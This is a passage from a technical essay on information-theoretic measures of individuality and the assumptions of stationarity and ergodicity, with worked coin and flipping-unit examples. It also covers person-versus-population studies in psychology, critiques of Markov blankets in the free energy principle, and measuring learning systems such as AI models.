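A researcher who can't repeat the process can assume a formula for the mechanism and estimate its few parameters. If the two-state unit is known to flip equally easily in both directions, then $A^*=1-h(p)$, where $p$ is the chance of a flip. A 100-step record with no flips would occur less than 5 percent of the time if $p$ were above 0.03, so you can conclude with reasonable confidence that $A^*$ lies between 0.81 and 1. Counting gave 0 for the same record. The higher estimate depends on the assumption of symmetry, because a unit that has been on throughout provides no evidence about how easily it would leave the off state.

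*A Tutorial on Time-Evolving Dynamical Bayesian Inference* (2013) allows parameters to change over time. It fits equations for interacting oscillators, such as the heart and the lungs, in successive time windows to track how the interaction changes. Estimating a few parameters takes less data than estimating a whole table of frequencies, so the windows can be shorter, but the equations must have the right form.

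We can compute these measures without observing the system visit its states, but only if we know its complete mechanism. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a method that derives the stationary distribution from the dynamics and uses it to compute entropy and transfer entropy. *Collective is different* (2025), a study of how patterns organize themselves, starts from known transition rates, simulates many histories, and averages the transfer entropy at each moment. This also works for a system that hasn't reached its steady state, where the input distribution is still changing but the mechanism is fixed.

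### Scores for single moments

Pointwise measures keep the separate terms of the sum instead of the average. The pointwise version of $A^*$ for one step is

$$i(s_n;s_{n+1})=\log_2\frac{P(s_{n+1}\mid s_n)}{P(s_{n+1})}$$

For the flipping unit, the pointwise mutual information between the present and next states is 0.999 bits at each step on which the unit stays put, and $-8.97$ bits at a flip. The negative value means that the flip was less likely given the present state than it would have been without that information. The average, weighted by how often each case occurs, is 0.989 bits. In the record without flips, every step scores 0.999 bits, so the result is no longer zero, but only because the probabilities 0.999 and 0.5 came from outside the record. With the record's own frequencies, each step scores $\log_2(1/1)=0$. Pointwise measures show when information flows, but they need a probability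 model as much as the averages do.

In *Agentic Information Theory*, Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025) study such values as signals that an agent produces while it observes its environment. At each step, the agent can register how surprising the latest observation was, or how much of it the past predicted. Someone monitoring the agent would want to know whether these signals are stationary and ergodic, because that affects whether their time averages are meaningful.

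Crutchfield and Jurgens show that the signals are stationary and ergodic if the environment is. A fixed function applied to a sliding window over a stationary process has a stationary output, because shifting the input in time only shifts the output. If the process is also ergodic, so is the output. Probabilities of observations are functions of this kind, and so are all the pointwise measures, which are built by adding and subtracting logarithms of those probabilities.

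For example, take an environment that emits 0s and 1s at random but never two 0s in a row. After a 0, the next symbol is certain to be 1, so its surprise is 0 bits. After a 1, both symbols are equally likely, so the surprise is 1 bit. The time average of the surprise converges to two thirds of a bit, the environment's entropy rate.

The results assume that the environment is stationary, that the agent's internal model is fixed from the start, and that the agent only watches, without acting on what it sees. They also assume that the agent is synchronized, meaning that it has learned from its observations which state the environment is in. Before then, the signals can be nonstationary even if the environment is stationary. Crutchfield and Jurgens illustrate this with an environment whose 1s come in blocks of even length. An agent that has seen only 1s can't tell whether it is in the middle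 of a pair until a 0 arrives.

Their proof covers only functions of a limited window, so it does not cover this example, where a block of 1s can be arbitrarily long. The conclusion still holds, because a function of the whole past also preserves stationarity and ergodicity if the same function applies at every step.

Signals can meet all these conditions and still give wrong values if the agent's model is wrong. Crutchfield and Jurgens distinguish information relative to whatever model an agent uses, which they call subjective, from information relative to the environment's smallest optimal predictor. Suppose an agent watches the flipping unit with a fixed model in which flips have a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.001. Its surprise signal is stationary and ergodic, but the time average converges to 0.155 bits per step, while the true entropy rate is 0.011. The average of its pointwise scores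 converges to an $A^*$ of 0.845 bits instead of 0.989, and a longer record won't correct either error.

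## Recognizing when one record cannot stand for the ensemble

A long enough record corrects the score of a unit that flips once in a thousand steps, because the unit eventually visits both states in the right proportions. No record is long enough for a nonergodic process, such as repeatedly tossing one coin drawn from the bag of two-headed and two-tailed coins, because every toss of that coin gives the same result.

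### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose half the coins in a drawer land heads with probability 0.1 and half with probability 0.9, and they all look alike. You take one out and toss it forever. The system's state is the latest result.

Successive tosses of any one coin are independent, so if you know which kind you have, organismal individuality, $A^*$, is 0 bits. If you don't know, heads and tails are equally likely on every toss. Two successive tosses differ with probability $0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1=0.18$, whichever coin it is. Therefore

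$$A^*=H(S_{n+1})-H(S_{n+1}\mid S_n)=1-h(0.18)=1-0.68=0.32$$

Heads on one toss makes it more likely that the coin is the one that lands heads with probability 0.9, which makes heads more likely on the next toss. You can tell from the whole past which of the two coins is being tossed, so the past has $1-h(0.1)$, or 0.53 bits, of mutual information with the next toss and 1 bit with the whole future. Ten tosses already have 0.995 bits of mutual information with the following ten.

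Crutchfield and Marzen (2015), in *Signatures of Infinity*, separate the two sources of such information. If $\Theta$ is the kind of coin, then

$$I(\text{past};\text{future})=I(\text{past};\text{future}\mid\Theta)+I(\text{past};\text{future};\Theta)$$

The first term is the memory within each process, which is 0 for the coins. The second is the information that past and future share because both depend on $\Theta$, and it equals 1 bit. If the bias can take any value between 0 and 1, the second term grows without limit, like $\tfrac12\log_2 N$ for $N$ tosses on each side. Quadrupling $N$ then adds about 1 bit, although the tosses of each coin are still independent.

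Pooling can also hide a dependence. Suppose half the units in a box flip with probability 0.1 at each step and the other half with probability 0.9. Each kind has an $A^*$ of 0.53 bits, because a unit's present state is a good guide to its next one. If we don't know which kind a unit is, its probability of flipping is 0.5 and $A^*$ is 0.

The coin's score also depends on how you classify the bias. If you count it as part of the environment, $A^*$ is still 0.32, but colonial individuality, $A$, is 0 and environmental determination, $nC$, is 0.21. If you count it as part of the system's state, $A^*$ is 1 bit, because the bias never changes.

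### Every stationary process is a drawer of coins

According to the ergodic decomposition theorem, every stationary process is a mixture of stationary ergodic ones. For any event $B$ that depends on finitely many steps,

$$P(B)=\int \mu(B)\,dW(\mu)$$

where $\mu$ ranges over stationary ergodic processes and $W$ is a probability distribution over them. For the drawer, $W$ gives one half to each kind of coin. Ryabko (2019), in *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series*, describes this as drawing an ergodic process first and then letting it generate the data, so any one record comes from a single ergodic process.

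*Rademacher complexity of stationary sequences* (2011) concludes that someone with a single record from a stationary source loses nothing by assuming the source is ergodic. That is true for forecasting this coin. But the assumption also determines what the score describes, because it removes the second term in Crutchfield and Marzen's formula and the 0.32 bits that term contributes.

De Finetti's theorem is an important special case. Call an infinite sequence of tosses exchangeable if reordering any finite number of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Bruno de Finetti proved that the probability of a particular run of $n$ tosses with $k$ heads must then have the form

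$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int_0^1\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,dW(\theta)$$

This is the probability you would get by drawing a bias $\theta$ from $W$ and tossing a coin with that bias. Someone who thinks the order of the tosses is irrelevant must therefore bet as if the coin had a fixed but unknown bias, whether or not they believe in physical chances.

By the theorem, the probability of two heads in a row minus the square of the probability of heads equals the variance of $\theta$. For the drawer, this is $0.41-0.25=0.16$. A positive variance makes successive tosses dependent, so anyone who regards their order as irrelevant and is uncertain of the bias must assign the coin a positive $A^*$.

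### What the 0.32 bits describe

| What the probabilities describe | $A^*$, in bits |
|---|---|
| Coins in the drawer | 0.32 |
| This coin's own long run of tosses | 0 |
| This coin's physical chances, once it is out of the drawer | 0 |
| Beliefs of someone who has seen no tosses | 0.32 |
| Beliefs after one head | 0.09 |
| Beliefs after two heads | 0.004 |

The score of 0.32 measures real variety among the coins if the probabilities are frequencies in the drawer, and it stays the same however often you toss one coin. If the probabilities are your beliefs about a coin, the score comes from your ignorance and soon disappears as you toss it. For example, if every coin in the drawer had bias 0.9 but you thought that half had bias 0.1, your score would be 0.32 even though the coins were all the same.

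A defender of the measures could fairly reply that the coin carries its bias from past to future, which explains the 1 bit that the whole past and future share. But the bias persists in the same way as the frozen unit's state, so the coin's score depends on which other biases it might have had. If the drawer held only 0.9 coins, the same coin would score 0.

### What no test can settle

No test of a single record can reliably detect that the record comes from a nonergodic process. Suppose a test eventually classifies almost every record of every stationary ergodic process as ergodic. A stationary nonergodic process is a mixture of stationary ergodic processes, and almost every record it produces is a typical record of one of them, so the test will eventually classify that record as ergodic too.

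Stationarity can't be tested against every alternative either. Ryabko explains that the alternative "anything else" is too broad, because it includes the distribution that gives probability one to exactly the data you have. The standard tests avoid this by assuming a particular kind of model, often a linear one. In *Stationarity as a Path Property with Applications in Time Series Analysis*, Shen and Wirjanto (2015) instead ask which records should count as evidence against stationarity. A record that rises at every step should count, because a stationary process almost never produces one, but a constant record never should.

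*An impossibility result for process discrimination* (2008) proves that, even if all processes are assumed to be stationary and ergodic, no procedure can reliably determine from two ever-longer records whether the same process generated both. This is because frequencies can converge arbitrarily slowly. For any procedure, there is a process whose records look alike until the procedure returns "same", then look different until it returns "different", and so on forever. Therefore, no procedure can detect whether a system's probabilities changed partway through a record. But if you know that there was exactly one change, you can estimate where it happened.

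Ryabko also gives an exact criterion for when a test of a hypothesis can keep the rate of false alarms below a chosen level and eventually detect every violation. Such a test against all other stationary ergodic processes exists if and only if, for every process that members of the hypothesis can approximate arbitrarily closely, a randomly drawn ergodic component of that process satisfies the hypothesis with probability one.

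If two units that rarely flip follow the same rule, and flips become ever rarer, then in the limit each unit is on forever or off forever. With probability one half, one is on and the other is off. Always on and always off are different ergodic processes, so the hypothesis "same rule" fails the criterion. A test with a false-alarm rate below one quarter must return "same" even when one unit has been on and the other off throughout, however long the records are.

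Added assumptions recover a good deal:

- If both units are ergodic Markov chains, whose next state depends only on the present one, a test exists that eventually gives the right answer about "same rule". It works because the influence of the starting state fades exponentially.
- You can test whether a process needs at most $k$ past steps to predict its future, against all other stationary ergodic processes. This helps when choosing the states.
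- *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process* (2021) gives an eventually correct test of whether the dependence between distant parts of a record, added up over all distances, stays below a chosen bound.

Independence is harder to test. *Independence clustering (without a matrix)* (2017) shows that no test with a fixed confidence level can decide whether two stationary ergodic records are independent. The records of a system and its environment are such a pair, and Chang and colleagues call informational closure trivial when the system and environment are independent.

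A test can be "eventually correct" in two senses. Its chance of error may shrink to zero as records grow, or it may, on almost every record, stop making errors at some point. Someone with one record wants the second kind of test. Yao (2026), in *Weak but Not Strong Asymptotic Testability*, constructed two families of stationary ergodic processes for which a test of the first kind exists but no test of the second kind does.

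### Drift that depends on the description

The coin could also change over time, with a 0.001 chance at each toss that its probability of heads switches between 0.1 and 0.9. Given the actual history of its bias, the process is nonstationary because the probability of heads changes over time. If you instead treat the bias as a hidden variable that follows this switching rule and is equally likely to start at either value, the tosses form a stationary ergodic process. $A^*$ is again 0.32, but now a single record much longer than 1,000 tosses gives that value.

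The same ambiguity arises in bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) shows that the usual definition of a nonstationary bandit, one whose reward distribution changes over time, can classify the same bandit as both stationary and nonstationary. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (2022) defines a bandit as stationary if its rewards are exchangeable. By that definition, the changing coin is a nonstationary bandit, although its tosses are a stationary process.

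A clock can have the same effect as a hidden variable. Suppose a lamp is on for twelve hours and off for twelve, and you look at it every hour. If you know the time, the lamp's state is always certain and $A^*$ is 0. If you have no idea what time it is, the lamp is on with probability one half at every step, so the process is stationary and $A^*$ is $1-h(1/12)$, or 0.59 bits. If the state also includes the unknown hour, $A^*$ rises to $\log_2 24$, or 4.6 bits. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) recommends treating predictable differences, such as those between day and night, as part of the context.

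Adding the hour of day to the state works because each hour recurs. Adding a colony's age to its state also makes the mechanism the same at every step, but no age recurs, so the record contains only one observation for each entry in the mechanism, and no stationary distribution exists.

### What populations reveal about people

A score computed across a flask of bacteria treats differences between cells as if they were uncertainty about one cell. Psychologists make a similar substitution when they infer processes within a person from differences between people, and some have measured the resulting error. Their studies concern correlations, and none computes $A^*$.

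Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, cite typing as an example. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster.

Fisher and colleagues reanalyzed six datasets that followed people over time. In the first, 78 people, some with anxiety or depression and some healthy, rated their feelings four times a day for 30 days. The researchers analyzed these ratings both within each person over time and across people at a single occasion. The averages agreed for 14 of 15 variables, but the correlations often didn't. Computed across people, the correlation between depressed mood and loss of pleasure averaged 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.07 from one occasion to another. Computed within each person, it averaged 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.23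 from one person to another.

Fisher and colleagues compared nine such correlations. The average values agreed in four. In all nine, the correlations varied 2.09 to 4 times as much from person to person as from occasion to occasion. Chance doesn't explain the spread between people, because with 130 independent ratings per person it would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.07 for the correlation between mood and pleasure. The spread stayed about as wide when they removed the dependence between successive ratings.

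They also report that the variables themselves vary 3.79 to 13.2 times as much within people as between them, but this is weaker evidence. Their between-person standard deviation for depressed mood is 2.8 points on a 100-point scale, which is implausibly small for a group that mixes depressed and healthy people. That figure is probably the standard deviation of the group's average across occasions.

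A group result can hide differences between individuals. *Person, Population, Mechanism* points out that the correlation between fear and avoidance was positive in every comparison across people, but absent in some individuals and negative in a few, who seemed more likely to approach a situation when afraid. An article in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science* documents published claims that describe only a minority of a study's participants, sometimes a tiny one. In its survey, most researchers and laypeople took such claims to describe most participants.

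The largest of the newer studies, *Nonergodicity and Simpson’s paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* (Mistry, Branigan and colleagues, 2026), analyzed brain scans of 4,423 young people who had to press a button quickly but hold back when a stop signal appeared. People who were slower to stop showed less activity in many frontal and parietal regions, but within one person, slower stopping went with more activity there. The speed of stopping on each trial was estimated with a model, but the relationship between brain activity and directly measured reaction times also reversed in several brain networks.

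An average over within-person results can also be misleading. Mistry and colleagues divided the participants by whether their expectation of a stop signal rose or fell as more trials passed without one. In half of the brain networks, the within-person association between stopping speed and activity had opposite signs in the two groups.

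## The dispute over steady states in the free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle began as a theory of the brain and grew into a theory of anything that persists. According to the principle, a thing with the right kind of statistical boundary behaves as if it were inferring what lies outside that boundary. Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid Life*, discuss the principle alongside the measures of Krakauer and colleagues, as another way of deciding what counts as a system. The first versions of the principle assumed that living things are ergodic, and later versions assumed that they are in a steady state. Critics attacked both assumptions.

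### A boundary that comes and goes

The boundary in question is a Markov blanket, a term from the theory of networks of random variables. Let $X$ be the states inside a thing, $B$ the states of its boundary and $E$ the states outside. $B$ is a Markov blanket if someone who knows $B$ learns nothing more about the inside by looking outside:

$$I(X;E\mid B)=0$$

This is a conditional mutual information, so the same object can have a blanket under one distribution and none under another.

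In a simple example, an inside unit $X$, a boundary unit $B$ and an outside unit $E$ each have two states. At every step, $X$ and $E$ both copy $B$, which flips with probability $p$. $X$ and $E$ never affect each other. Once the process has settled, both show the boundary's previous state. Knowing only the boundary's present state leaves its previous state uncertain, and seeing $E$ removes that uncertainty. So $I(X;E\mid B)=h(p)$, the binary entropy of $p$. The blanket is perfect if the boundary never flips, but at $p=0.5$, $X$ and $E$ share a full bit of information even when the boundary's present state is known.

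Whether a boundary is a Markov blanket also depends on the starting distribution. If the three units start from independent coin tosses, the boundary is a blanket at first but not one step later, even though the rules haven't changed. If a single known history has probability one, every conditional mutual information is zero, so every boundary is a blanket, including one that cuts through an organism.

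### Friston's ergodic density

Friston (2013) argued in *Life as we know it* that any ergodic system with a Markov blanket will appear to maintain its own structure. The share of time the system spends in each state is the probability of finding it there at a random moment, and Friston calls these probabilities the ergodic density, $p$.

The argument uses this density twice. First, the system's average motion can be written as a climb towards the states it occupies most, combined with a circulation among equally common states. The inside takes part in the climb although it has no direct access to the outside. Friston interprets this as inference. Each internal state $x$ stands for a belief $q_x$ about the outside, and the motion lowers a quantity called free energy:

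$$F(x,b)=-\log p(x,b)+D\big[q_x(e)\,\|\,p(e\mid x,b)\big]$$

The first term in the free energy formula is the surprise of the system's own state, and surprise is large for rare states. $D$ measures how far the system's belief is from the true probabilities of the outside states, and is zero when they match. In an ergodic system, the long-run average of surprise equals entropy, so a system that keeps its free energy low also keeps its states from dispersing. This connects the formula to staying alive.

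Friston's list of the attributes of living things begins with "biological systems are ergodic". *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* more plainly describes living as revisiting certain characteristic states. This fits body temperature, but a butterfly doesn't turn back into a caterpillar, and every organism dies. Taken literally, a long-run average over an organism's states reflects almost entirely its states after death, because the time it spent alive is a vanishing share of the total.

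Friston had limited the account to processes lasting seconds to hours, which avoids this problem for cells. The density is therefore defined for a chosen window of time.

A related objection applies whichever window is chosen. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer belong to the enactive school, which holds that an organism makes sense of its world through its history of interactions. According to Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues' summary, the three argue that a theory that ignores this history is incompatible with the enactive view of life.

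### Steady states and two critiques

Later statements of the principle require a nonequilibrium steady state, in which the probabilities stay constant while energy flows through the system. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) defines a system as something that maintains such a state "over an appreciable length of time". This assumption is more plausible for an animal than ergodicity. But a steady state need not be ergodic, so the modeller has to specify which ensemble of animals the probability density describes.

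In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) found two definitions of the blanket in Friston's papers. The first requires a mechanism in which inside and outside influence each other only through the boundary. The second requires the steady-state density to have the conditional independence defined above. They gave counterexamples showing that neither definition implies the other. The three units also show that the first does not imply the second, because they satisfy the first for every $p$ but the second only if the boundary never flips or always flips.

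Biehl and colleagues also showed that Friston's central lemma can fail when both definitions hold. Sometimes no belief $q_x$ makes the free energy formula describe the motion, and when one does, it can be arbitrarily far from the true probabilities. Newer versions attach the belief to the most likely internal state given the boundary. This avoids the counterexamples, but the most likely state is a function of the boundary alone, so it is unclear why the belief should be attributed to the inside.

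Biehl and colleagues posted their critique in January 2020, and Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied the next month in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*. They wrote that some of the critics' observations "are correct and none confound the FEP". They accepted that the two definitions are independent and restricted the principle to systems that satisfy both. They stipulated the steady state, and interpreted the gap between belief and truth as the difference between approximate and exact inference. The reply protects the principle by narrowing it, which leaves open how many real things it still covers.

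Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tried to find out for the simplest suitable systems, linear ones with weak coupling and random noise. They split the boundary into sensory states $s$, which the inside does not directly affect, and active states $a$, which the outside does not directly affect. To second order in the coupling strengths $C$, the dependence left between outside and inside is

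$$H_{ex}\approx-\frac{1}{4\sigma^2}\left(C_{es}C_{xs}^{\top}+C_{ea}C_{xa}^{\top}\right)$$

Here $C_{es}$ is how strongly the sensory states drive the outside, the other coefficients are defined the same way, and $\sigma^2$ sets the strength of the noise. There is a blanket only if $H_{ex}$ is zero. If a part of the boundary drives both sides, it leaves a trace in each, as in the three-unit example. $H_{ex}$ is then zero only if the traces cancel, which happens only for special values of the coefficients. Other assumptions in the derivation require interactions between agent and environment to be symmetric, which Aguilera and colleagues think unlikely in living things.

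Heins and Da Costa (2022) replied in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* that whether such systems are rare depends on the distribution of systems being considered. If couplings are local, the relevant matrices of large systems are mostly zeros, so the products vanish with high probability. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) likewise concludes that blankets are rare in small systems and ubiquitous in large ones. Heins and Da Costa are right that rarity depends on the distribution, but they leave open whether realistic models meet their conditions.

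Aguilera and colleagues had a second objection, which a system's size alone doesn't obviously remove. The principle describes the average motion of trajectories that share a boundary state, and this average can differ greatly from the motion of any one of them. In one of their examples, a system of two variables spirals in towards a resting point, while the average motion given the boundary state points away from it. They compare this with evolution, where a population may maximize fitness on average, but knowing this is little help in predicting what one animal will do next.

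### Paths instead of states

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) moved the theory from states to paths, meaning whole trajectories over an interval. A blanket now requires the inside's path to be independent of the outside's path, given the boundary's path. The paper does not assume that a steady state exists.

This answers the objection about the two definitions, at least in the cases it was meant for. In the example of the three units, knowing the boundary's whole path includes knowing its previous state, so the leak disappears for every $p$. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, add that systems with a blanket over paths generally have none in their steady-state density, so the earlier theory defined blankets on the wrong distribution.

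Beck and Ramstead also say that path blankets are guaranteed to exist, but this needs two conditions:

- **Each part of the boundary must take its input from one side only.** Beck and Ramstead's general equations let both sides drive the same boundary variable. Put one switch of the staircase lamp inside, the other outside, and make the lamp the boundary. The switches are independent until you see the lamp, and then they share 1 bit, however long you watch it. Friston's division into sensory and active states rules this case out.
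- **Inside and outside must not start out correlated in a way the boundary doesn't show.** The welded switches with signs beside them share 1 bit because the factory matched them, and no later record of a boundary between switch and sign would account for it. A bird that remembers where it hid its food is in the same position if the record starts after the hiding.

The path version therefore still depends on a starting distribution.

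Friston and colleagues' formulation partly answers the objection that organisms develop and age. It doesn't require a system to return to an earlier state, and it allows probabilities to change during the interval. But Friston and colleagues still assume that the rules of motion stay fixed over a "suitably small" period and that the noise is Gaussian, with the same statistics throughout. They treat learning as a slow change in parameters, separate from the fast changes in state. An hour in a caterpillar's life fits these assumptions, but its metamorphosis doesn't fit within one interval unless the state includes everything that changes.

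A theory of the most likely path answers the objection about averages only for some systems. Large systems whose random fluctuations cancel out follow their most likely path, so the theory describes them. A small, noisy system can stray far from its most likely path, so the criticism by Aguilera and colleagues still applies to it.

No version of the free energy principle supplies the probabilities for a particular organism. A record of a thousand steps contains a thousand samples of the organism's state but only one sample of its path over that interval. The probability of that path has to come from the assumed equation of motion and noise.

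The path version has not replaced the older steady-state version. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) still presents the principle for steady states, and *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* defines the blanket over paths but describes the inside as a nonequilibrium steady state.

### Finding blankets that move

Friston wrote in 2013 that a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket, because the flux of gas destroys any pattern of molecules almost at once. Beck and Ramstead use a burning fuse as a main example of something that has one. They treat the blanket as a role that different bits of matter play in turn, so it can move.

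Allowing this produces too many blankets, since every element of a medium has one at every moment. To choose among them, Beck and Ramstead add a principle of parsimony. They prefer the labelling of elements as object, boundary or environment that gives the simplest description of the whole system's motion.

Their algorithm fits a probability model to the data. A few hidden variables summarize the object, the boundary and the environment, and they evolve by linear rules with Gaussian noise. Each observed element is labeled as part of one of the three, and its label can change over time, though never directly from object to environment. The researchers fit the model at least ten times and keep the fit with the highest lower bound on the log probability of the data. The model doesn't require the observed process to be stationary, but its rules and label-switching probabilities are the same at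 every step.

For the fuse, the training data were 200 simulated flames, each recorded at 200 positions and 800 time points. The best fits labelled the burning zone as the object and stopped labelling it when the flame went out. Some poorer fits labelled the burned part of the fuse instead.

Applied to Newton's cradle, a row of hanging balls that transmit an impact from one end to the other, the algorithm most often labeled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment. The second most common result labeled the still balls as the boundary between a ball on the left and a ball on the right. Beck and Ramstead welcome both results because people see the toy in both ways.

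Beck and Ramstead say that their experiments settle the debate over moving boundaries. The experiments show that a model of this family can follow a flame, which refutes the claim that blankets must stay attached to fixed matter. But the probabilities came from 200 flames and a linear model, so the experiments don't show that a single flame has its own distribution. Beck and Ramstead also warn that their model can't be relied on for prediction, because it treats every nonlinear effect as noise and, without data, its labels soon become uniformly random. They deny that the labels have metaphysical significance and value them for compressing data. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the method to product design, similarly separates the mathematics from its interpretation. Its derivations use the blanket as a formal property and the algorithm that finds it, and it treats calling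 the result a physical surface as an interpretation.

### A test on spots that divide

Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, tested the older condition, which concerns states at one moment, in a simulated chemical reaction that forms spots that feed on a substrate, compete, divide and die. The full theory requires a steady-state density over about two million variables, which nobody could estimate. Pearson therefore summarized each spot by the average concentration of one chemical in its core, the same average in a ring around it, and the flow of two chemicals across its edge, with the flow serving as the boundary.

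Across 96,315 observations of spots in one long run, core and ring shared about 0.11 bits. Conditioning on the flow, the proposed blanket, raised this to about 0.19 bits. Pearson's explanation is that the flow depends on the concentrations on both sides of the edge, so once the flow is known, the concentration on one side gives information about the concentration on the other. Conditioning on the concentrations at the edge instead lowered the figure to about 0.09 bits.

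A band of surrounding chemicals about as thick as the spot's radius screened the spot from the chemicals farther out. Pearson notes that any field with short-range interactions would do the same, and that this is not evidence of inference. The result supports the view that Markov blankets are common in large systems with local coupling, which also makes them a poor way to pick out individuals.

Pearson repeated the simpler, linear part of the test on 2,500 separate runs, and the correlations closely matched those from the single long run. Pearson treats this match as weak, informal support for ergodicity. That support applies to the whole field, where new spots keep replacing dead ones. Each spot grows and then divides or dies, so the probabilities describe a spot picked at random from the population.

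## Measuring a system that learns, such as an AI model

Every estimate from a single record assumes that the mechanism $\varphi$ stays the same while you count transitions, but learning changes it. Suppose a unit flips its state with probability 0.1 at each step until, halfway through the record, training raises that probability to 0.9. Its organismal individuality, $A^*$, is 0.53 bits before and after training, but counting transitions over the whole record gives 0, as pooling a box of both kinds of unit did. A longer record with the same proportions has the same error.

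You could cut the record in two here. But a system that learns a little at every step may never follow the same transition table twice. Its record would then hold at most one observation of each table.

### Put the weights in the state, or stop the learning

One repair is to count whatever learning changes as part of the system's state. In a neural network, that means the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The enlarged state has a fixed mechanism again, as long as the training procedure itself stays the same. If $W$ stands for the weights and $S$ for the rest of the state, and the weights don't change during the step you measure, then

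$$A^*=H(W)+I(S_{n+1};S_n\mid W)$$

The trained unit now scores $1+0.53=1.53$ bits. The extra bit specifies which of the two flipping rules the unit follows. It is a full bit because each rule applies to half the record.

This repair is useless for a single record of a real network because the weights almost never return to earlier values. The ant colony had the same problem, since its days never recur. A million training steps give an $A^*$ of about 19.9 bits, whether the network learned to translate or its weights changed at random.

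The other fix is to stop the learning, as Ingel and colleagues do, and measure the system as it stands. This is far easier with software than with animals. Each snapshot has its own $\varphi$ and score. But the unit scores 0.53 in both snapshots even though training reversed its behaviour, so comparing their scores can miss learning altogether.

A language model with fixed weights still adapts its answers to what a user told it earlier in the conversation. Whether this counts as learning depends on which changes in behaviour you decide to count. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about adaptivity in general. Whether or not it counts as learning, the conversation so far has to be part of the state.

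### A counter that learns a coin's bias

The first repair works exactly for a learner simple enough to analyze by hand. In *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, Biehl and Kanai study a system that counts how often each outcome occurs in repeated random draws. For a coin, it keeps one count of heads and one of tails.

You can read the counts as a belief about the coin. Suppose the counter starts with one imaginary head and one imaginary tail. After seven real heads and three real tails it holds 8 and 4, which corresponds to a probability of 8/12 that the next toss will be heads. Bayesian inference gives the same probability if you start by treating every bias as equally likely. The counter only adds one to one of its two numbers at each toss, so its mechanism never changes.

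Biehl and Kanai calculate the counter's non-trivial informational closure (NTIC), with the environment taken to be all the tosses so far. Let $X_t$ be toss number $t$ and $C_t$ the number of heads after it. As before, NTIC is the information the environment has about the system's state minus environmental determination, $nC$:

$$\mathrm{NTIC}=I(X_1,\dots,X_t;\,C_t)-I(X_1,\dots,X_t;\,C_t\mid C_{t-1})$$

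The tosses completely determine the count, so the first term is the whole entropy of the count, $H(C_t)$. In the second term, the previous count is known, so the new count reveals the latest toss and nothing else. If the coin's bias is also known, earlier tosses don't help to predict the latest one, and the second term is $H(X_t)$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{NTIC}=H(C_t)-H(X_t)$$

For a fair coin, the count after four tosses is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, with probabilities 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. Its entropy is 2.03 bits, and NTIC is 1.03 bits. After 100 tosses the entropy is 4.37 bits and NTIC is 3.37 bits. The spread of the count grows with the square root of the number of tosses, so quadrupling the tosses adds about one bit to both quantities, without limit. The second term, $nC$, stays at 1 bit per toss, so the counter never becomes informationally closed.

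$A^*$ equals NTIC here because colonial individuality, $A$, is zero. Someone who knows every toss learns nothing more from the previous count. This depends on the environment's state including its whole past. If the environment is only the latest toss, $A$ at the fourth toss is the entropy of the count after three, 1.81 bits, so NTIC is $1.03-1.81=-0.78$ and the same counter looks colonial instead of organismal.

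The fair-coin numbers apply to an observer who knows the coin is fair. The table compares this observer with three others after 100 tosses.

| What the observer knows | Entropy of the count | Entropy of the latest toss, given the earlier count | NTIC, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 4.37 | 1 | 3.37 |
| Nothing, so every bias is equally likely | 6.66 | 0.73 | 5.93 |
| The coin always lands heads | 0 | 0 | 0 |
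| All 100 results | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the observer in the second row, every count from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so the first term is $\log_2 101 \approx 6.66$ bits. The second term is the entropy of the latest toss given the earlier count. Without that count, the toss has 1 bit of entropy for this observer too, but the count gives information about the bias, which reduces the entropy to 0.73 bits on average. Using 1 for the second term would give 5.66 bits instead of 5.93.

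The second row's 5.93 bits have two sources. About 3.2 bits come from chance variation in the tosses, which any count preserves, and they would remain even if the bias were known. The other 2.7 bits arise because the previous and present counts both carry information about the same unknown bias. In the first row there is nothing to learn about the coin, so all 3.37 bits come from chance variation.

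The score doesn't measure how much the counter has learned. In the third row, where the coin is two-headed, the counter's estimate rises from $1/2$ to $101/102$, towards the true value, while its NTIC stays at zero. The starting belief doesn't affect the score either. A counter that begins with 1,000 imaginary heads and 1,000 imaginary tails hardly changes its estimate in 100 tosses, while one that begins with a single imaginary toss of each kind may change it a lot, but both have the same NTIC. Biehl and Kanai also concluded that a version of NTIC for single moments can't indicate information gain, which is the size of the change in belief.

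### Predictive information and the number of things to learn

The 2.7 bits are also what the first 100 tosses reveal about all later tosses, because later tosses depend on earlier ones only through the bias. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, call the information that the past has about the future predictive information. They consider a process whose rule has $K$ unknown parameters, chosen at random once, before the data begin. After $N$ observations, the predictive information is approximately

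$$I_{\text{pred}}(N)\approx\frac K2\log_2 N$$

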